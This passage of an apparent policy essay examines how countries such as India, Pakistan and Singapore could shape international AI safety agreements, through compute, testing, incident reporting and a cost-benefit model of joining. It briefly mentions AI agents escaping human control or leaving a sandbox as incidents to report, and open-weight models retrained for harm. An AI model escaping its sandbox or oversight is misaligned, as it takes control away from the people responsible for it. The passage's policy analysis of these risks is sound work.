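These replies come from a few people in two countries, so they are not evidence of what officials in Rabat, Cairo or Dhaka think about a slowdown.

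### How much influence do bystanders have?

A government can want safer frontier models but have no way to bring them about. In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), all from the Kenyan group ILINA, argued that India, Singapore and some other countries have more influence over catastrophic risk than people assume. Most research on preventing an AI catastrophe had dealt with the United States, China and Europe. They described four ways in which other countries could matter. Three of these depend on how developers build models, and the fourth depends on diplomacy.

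Computing power could give India some influence over AI safety, because Indian law applies when a developer trains a dangerous model on a supercomputer or in a rented data centre there. India had about 1,575 megawatts of data centre capacity in November 2026, and the rating agency Crisil projects five times as much by March 2030, according to EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says*. The projected total of nearly 7,900 megawatts would be about a quarter of what data centres in the United States drew in 2025. India's influence is still mostly potential, because a developer who dislikes its rules can train somewhere else.

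Sunil Bharti Mittal, who chairs the Indian conglomerate Bharti Enterprises, thinks a cooling of American AI investment would bring more data centres to India. He was talking about markets, not safety. But if a safety agreement slowed data centre construction in the United States, India could profit by staying out, and the countries that had signed would badly want it to join.

Human feedback looks like a less promising source of influence than it did in 2023. Developers then relied heavily on people to compare a model's answers and pick the better one, and companies hired many of these people in poorer countries, whose governments could have set conditions on the work. Developers now also train models with automatic scoring, which doesn't need these workers. People who can tell whether a Bengali answer about microbiology is dangerous are harder to replace, so these countries' influence may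 be moving from training to testing.

The third route is through open-weight models, which somebody in Bangalore or Lahore could download and retrain into something more dangerous. These models have become much more capable since 2023. Hugging Face's staff used one, GLM-5.2, to analyse the July attack, and a model that can do that could probably help an attacker too. A government can punish people who misuse open models, but it will struggle to find them. The government has some bargaining power on this issue because other countries need its cooperation.

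Abungu and colleagues look at the arguments that poor countries have made in earlier negotiations. In climate talks, these countries argued that giving up fossil fuels would hold back growth, and in patent talks they argued that public health matters more than intellectual property. Abungu and colleagues ask what would happen if these countries decided that highly capable AI was crucial for their development. By 2026 something close to that had happened. The South Centre told the United Nations that AI was above all a development issue, and the governments that met in New Delhi endorsed a declaration that does not mention AI safety.

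Singapore has used diplomacy in the way the three researchers hoped. In September, its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety, although he thought it was too late to ask for a pause (Garekar, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*, 2026). CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026) reports that he wanted common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution. Singapore's example shows what a country without frontier models can propose, but Singapore is a rich city-state with its own safety institute, so its example doesn't show what the nine countries want.

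India's record is more mixed. Its minister has urged the leading AI countries to share principles for evaluation, but the declaration India negotiated as host contains none. The Hindustan Times opinion piece *The door is open* (2026) urges the government to use this opportunity to set an example for emerging economies. Velamakanni favours working through the Global Partnership on AI, a forum that began with the G7 and now includes India. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*, from IDSA, a defence institute in Delhi, points out two weaknesses of the forum: China is not a member, and nobody holds members to account for carrying out its projects.

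Indian experts also talk about the size of the Indian market, which is not among the four routes. India has many users, but *AI investment surges in India, but adoption stays low* (Basu, 2026) reports that only 3.5% of its firms pay for AI software or subscriptions, compared with 23.1% in the United States. An AI company shut out of India would lose little revenue today, but it would also lose the chance to sell to the other 96.5% of firms, which probably matters more to its investors.

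### When is an agreement worth joining?

Suppose the main AI powers offered other countries a safety agreement for five years. A government that thought only about its own country's interests would join if

(1 − c) × r × L + B > G + c × K

L is the country's loss from a serious AI disaster, r is how much joining lowers the chance of one if the other members keep their promises, and c is the chance that an important member cheats. B is the value of any access or money the country gets for joining, and G is the growth it gives up. K is what it loses if it follows the rules while others break them, for example because a data centre moves abroad.

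Suppose a country produces $400 billion a year (the figures for this example are invented). A disaster would cost it $20 billion, or 5% of its yearly output, which is Ireri and colleagues' threshold for a severe economic loss. If the agreement cannot work without this country, joining lowers the chance of disaster by four percentage points. The chance of cheating is 25%, and K is $400 million. The country forgoes $700 million in growth, of which $500 million comes from waiting longer for stronger models and $200 million from its own duties.

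The agreement might also go ahead without this country, because the United States and China have most of the models. The country would then get most of the protection without joining. It would have to wait for stronger models whether it joined or not, so the only cost of joining would be the $200 million in duties. Joining would lower the chance of disaster by only another 0.2 points.

| Millions of dollars over five years | The agreement needs this country | The agreement goes ahead anyway |
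| --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm avoided by joining | 600 | 30 |
| Growth forgone by joining | 700 | 200 |
| Expected cost if others cheat | 100 | 100 |
| Balance with no offer | −200 | −270 |
| Balance with an offer worth 300 | +100 | +30 |

The offer changes only B, but that is enough to change the decision in both cases. It also makes the country willing to join at a higher risk of cheating. Where the agreement depends on this country, the chance of cheating below which it would join rises from about 8% without the offer to 33% with it.

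The second column shows the familiar problem of free-riding. A public good benefits people whether or not they help to pay for it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) assesses whether AI safety fits that description, using lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health. To the extent that it does, poor countries will be tempted to let others do the work, and so will rich countries without frontier models.

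These terms are hard to quantify, but there are hints about growth forgone. Velamakanni said in September that Indian companies would have five to ten years of work putting existing AI to use even if innovation stopped that day (Business Today, *India Inc has 5–10 years of AI implementation runway*, 2026). His members sell that work, so his estimate may be too high. But even if the true figure is half that, a delay of a few months at the frontier would cost most Indian firms very little.

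India's software exporters might even welcome a delay. Lan (2026), in *Can India shake off the label of being ‘shorted by AI’?*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, argues that AI may make the industry's traditional business model unsustainable. The evidence is thin so far. Lan reports a net loss of 1,427 jobs in one quarter, which is tiny for an industry that employs millions, and says software service exports grew by 8.2% over the year.

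### What could the AI powers offer?

The most detailed offer came before the New Delhi summit, from a workshop of experts from rich and poor countries. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Advancing safe and beneficial AI adoption in Global Majority countries* (2025) sets out four ways to share the benefits of AI:

- a public infrastructure of open models, multilingual data and computing credits, with Indian supercomputers as a possible first hub;
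- a report on how AI helps and harms people in poorer countries after its release, which those countries would lead;
- intellectual property arrangements, such as patent pools, that make it cheaper to use and adapt AI;
- coalitions of countries with the same need, such as electricity or skills, in place of a North and a South.

Digital Futures Lab's planned safety report resembles the second proposal. The infrastructure would probably most help a country like Nepal, which could not build it alone.

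None of these benefits depends on accepting a safety rule. Sharing them unconditionally is generous and may be right, and it could build goodwill or make a country better at testing models. But a benefit that everybody gets anyway adds nothing to B, so to attract a reluctant government, an agreement has to reserve some of the benefit for members.

Funding from richer countries has helped bring India and China into an international agreement before. Both stayed out of the 1987 Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, until richer countries agreed in 1990 to pay for the switch. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. However, the comparison makes an AI agreement look easier than it is, because substitutes for the chemicals existed and everyone knew what compliance meant.

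The Express Tribune's *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (2026), a Pakistani essay, recalls another bargain, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share peaceful nuclear technology. The essay raises the question of whether the Global South will own AI or only rent it. Nuclear history also shows why the powerful might prefer to rent AI out. Canada supplied India with a research reactor in the 1950s, and India used plutonium from it in its 1974 nuclear test.

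An open-weight model shared with clinics creates the same difficulty, because anyone can retrain it. A model that stays on an American server is easier to control, but its owner can switch it off, which is what Fahad Umer fears in Pakistan. Countries worried about being cut off therefore value the safest kind of access least. A contract guaranteeing service for ten years would help, but only as far as people in Islamabad trust American courts and export rules.

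### Shared incident reports

At an online leaders' meeting on frontier AI safety on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. According to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), he wanted countries and companies to learn from each other's failures.

Incident reporting also has support in India. The 2025 guidelines propose a national database of incidents, and Balaraman Ravindran wants mandatory reporting. Soumen Mandal of the research firm Counterpoint thinks an Indian commitment should include reports of serious problems, according to Business Standard.

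Organizations could disagree about what counts as an incident. A laboratory in San Francisco would report an AI agent that left its sandbox. The Indian database would also include cases where a faulty system refused someone a pension, and the Digital Rights Foundation in Pakistan would surely want to add wrongful arrests. If the same team reviewed all of these reports, it could miss the few about agents among thousands about deepfakes. Using a common form, but having a separate team review each kind of incident, would mostly solve this.

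Security is a more serious difficulty, because attackers can learn where to look from a report about an unfixed flaw. Software companies usually tell the people who can fix a flaw before publishing it. The nine countries would need some of their own security staff to be among those told early, or they would be the last to learn about each danger.

A reporting rule would have helped before the July attack only if it had covered alarms that staff thought harmless. People with no deadline to meet would then have seen the June alarm. Of the three measures, this one brings the two sides closest to agreement, and it costs a poor country almost nothing to join.

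### Joint testing

Both sides say they want more testing, but of different things. Under the White House accord, auditors will check whether AI systems work as their designers intended. These checks would catch an agent that breaks into another company, but could easily miss a model that works as intended in English and gives a woman in Bihar the wrong medical advice, if its designers never considered users like her.

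Indian researchers have concentrated on languages and clinical uses, and have mostly left weapons and hacking to others. Both kinds of work bear on the neglected question of whether a frontier model refuses to help with a pathogen or a cyberattack when asked in Bengali, Urdu or Moroccan Arabic. American and British testers need speakers of those languages who also know the science, and institutes in these regions need access to the models, so a joint test would help both.

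Secrecy is the main obstacle. A company may not want foreign officials to examine an unreleased model, and its government may forbid the company to show those officials the test questions. India also lacks a visible team to send. Testers could sensibly start with models that are already public, then move on to unreleased ones once they have shown that they can keep information confidential. India would have to join the safety institutes' network, or work closely with it, for this to happen.

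### A waiting period before stronger models

A waiting period would require a developer to hold back a much stronger model for some months while others test it and repair the weaknesses it can exploit. Western supporters of a slower pace see the delay as the benefit. In India, the bigger concern is who can use the model in the meantime.

S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's technology ministry, pointed out in July that the American government, once the loudest opponent of regulation, was "regulating access to certain frontier models" (IANS, *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus*, 2026). He took this as a sign that opinion had moved towards regulation. Regulating access also lets officials in Washington decide which foreigners get a model, and when.

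If American banks had three months to find and fix flaws in their software with a new model before Indian banks and criminals got it, the Indian banks would be worse protected than their American competitors. To Indian banks, that delay looks like a head start for those competitors. It would be much easier to accept if security teams from other countries could use the model, under supervision, from the first day.

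The delay should do these countries little harm. A firm that has never paid for AI software will hardly notice if the next model comes out in June instead of March. Yet Balakrishnan, who takes loss of control more seriously than most foreign ministers do, said he was against "just putting the brakes on AI", according to IANS's *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks* (2026). Of these measures, a delay that offers no access in return would probably be the hardest for Delhi or Islamabad to accept, even though it might do them less harm than they expect.

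### Does a wider meaning of safety block agreement?

Someone worried about human extinction from AI could object that each topic added to the negotiations gives governments another reason to refuse an agreement. If negotiators have to settle jobs, languages and bias first, they may never get to AI agents that escape human control.

The United States and Britain refused to sign the broad statement from the 2025 Paris summit, but neither refused mainly because of the subjects it added. The Bletchley Declaration was also broad, and the United States, China and India all accepted it, including its warning about catastrophic harm.

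Balakrishnan's own list of dangers is another counterexample, because he seemed able to worry about all of them at once. He told an audience in September that nobody has "absolute control of the kill switch", that AI could help rogue actors make biological or chemical weapons, and that realistic fakes damage public trust.

The time a convention takes is a better reason for concern. Balakrishnan mentioned the climate and law of the sea agreements as examples for an AI convention. Governments adopted the climate convention in 1992, and its first binding limits on emissions took effect in 2005. Thirteen years is far too long for a technology whose leading models change every few months. Countries could agree on a broad statement of aims and start an incident-reporting scheme at the same time.

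### Would a narrow agreement have enough support?

The opposite objection is that a deal among a few powers and companies would lack legitimacy. Such complaints are easy to find. The Express Tribune's *'AI must not deepen inequality'* (2026), a November report on Pakistan's IT minister, describes Global South countries as still outside AI governance. The industry experts who advised India not to copy the American accord also wanted government, universities, civil society and users to take part in any Indian version.

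Legitimacy matters more for some measures than for others. A promise by OpenAI to contain its agents protects a hospital in Tunis even if nobody there helped to write it. The same is true of most rules that apply only inside a frontier laboratory, and it would be a mistake to delay them until 190 countries agree. Legitimacy matters more for incident reports from Pakistani banks, limits on retrained open models and inspections of data centres in India, because these depend on governments that can refuse.

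India and Pakistan have already refused to sign one unequal agreement, the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons and asked all others not to acquire them. India called it discriminatory. Nearly every other country joined, and the treaty probably kept the number of nuclear states low, so an unequal agreement can do a great deal of good. But it didn't stop India and Pakistan from building nuclear weapons, and their rivalry is now the one that most worries nuclear strategists.

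In 2008, the countries that export nuclear technology allowed India to buy civilian reactors and fuel after it accepted international inspections of its civilian plants. India still has not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan asked for a similar arrangement and still resents not getting one. If the United States offered India early access to frontier models in return for inspections, and offered Pakistan nothing, it might gain a useful partner for AI safety but also push Pakistan further towards the Chinese-led organisation it has already joined.
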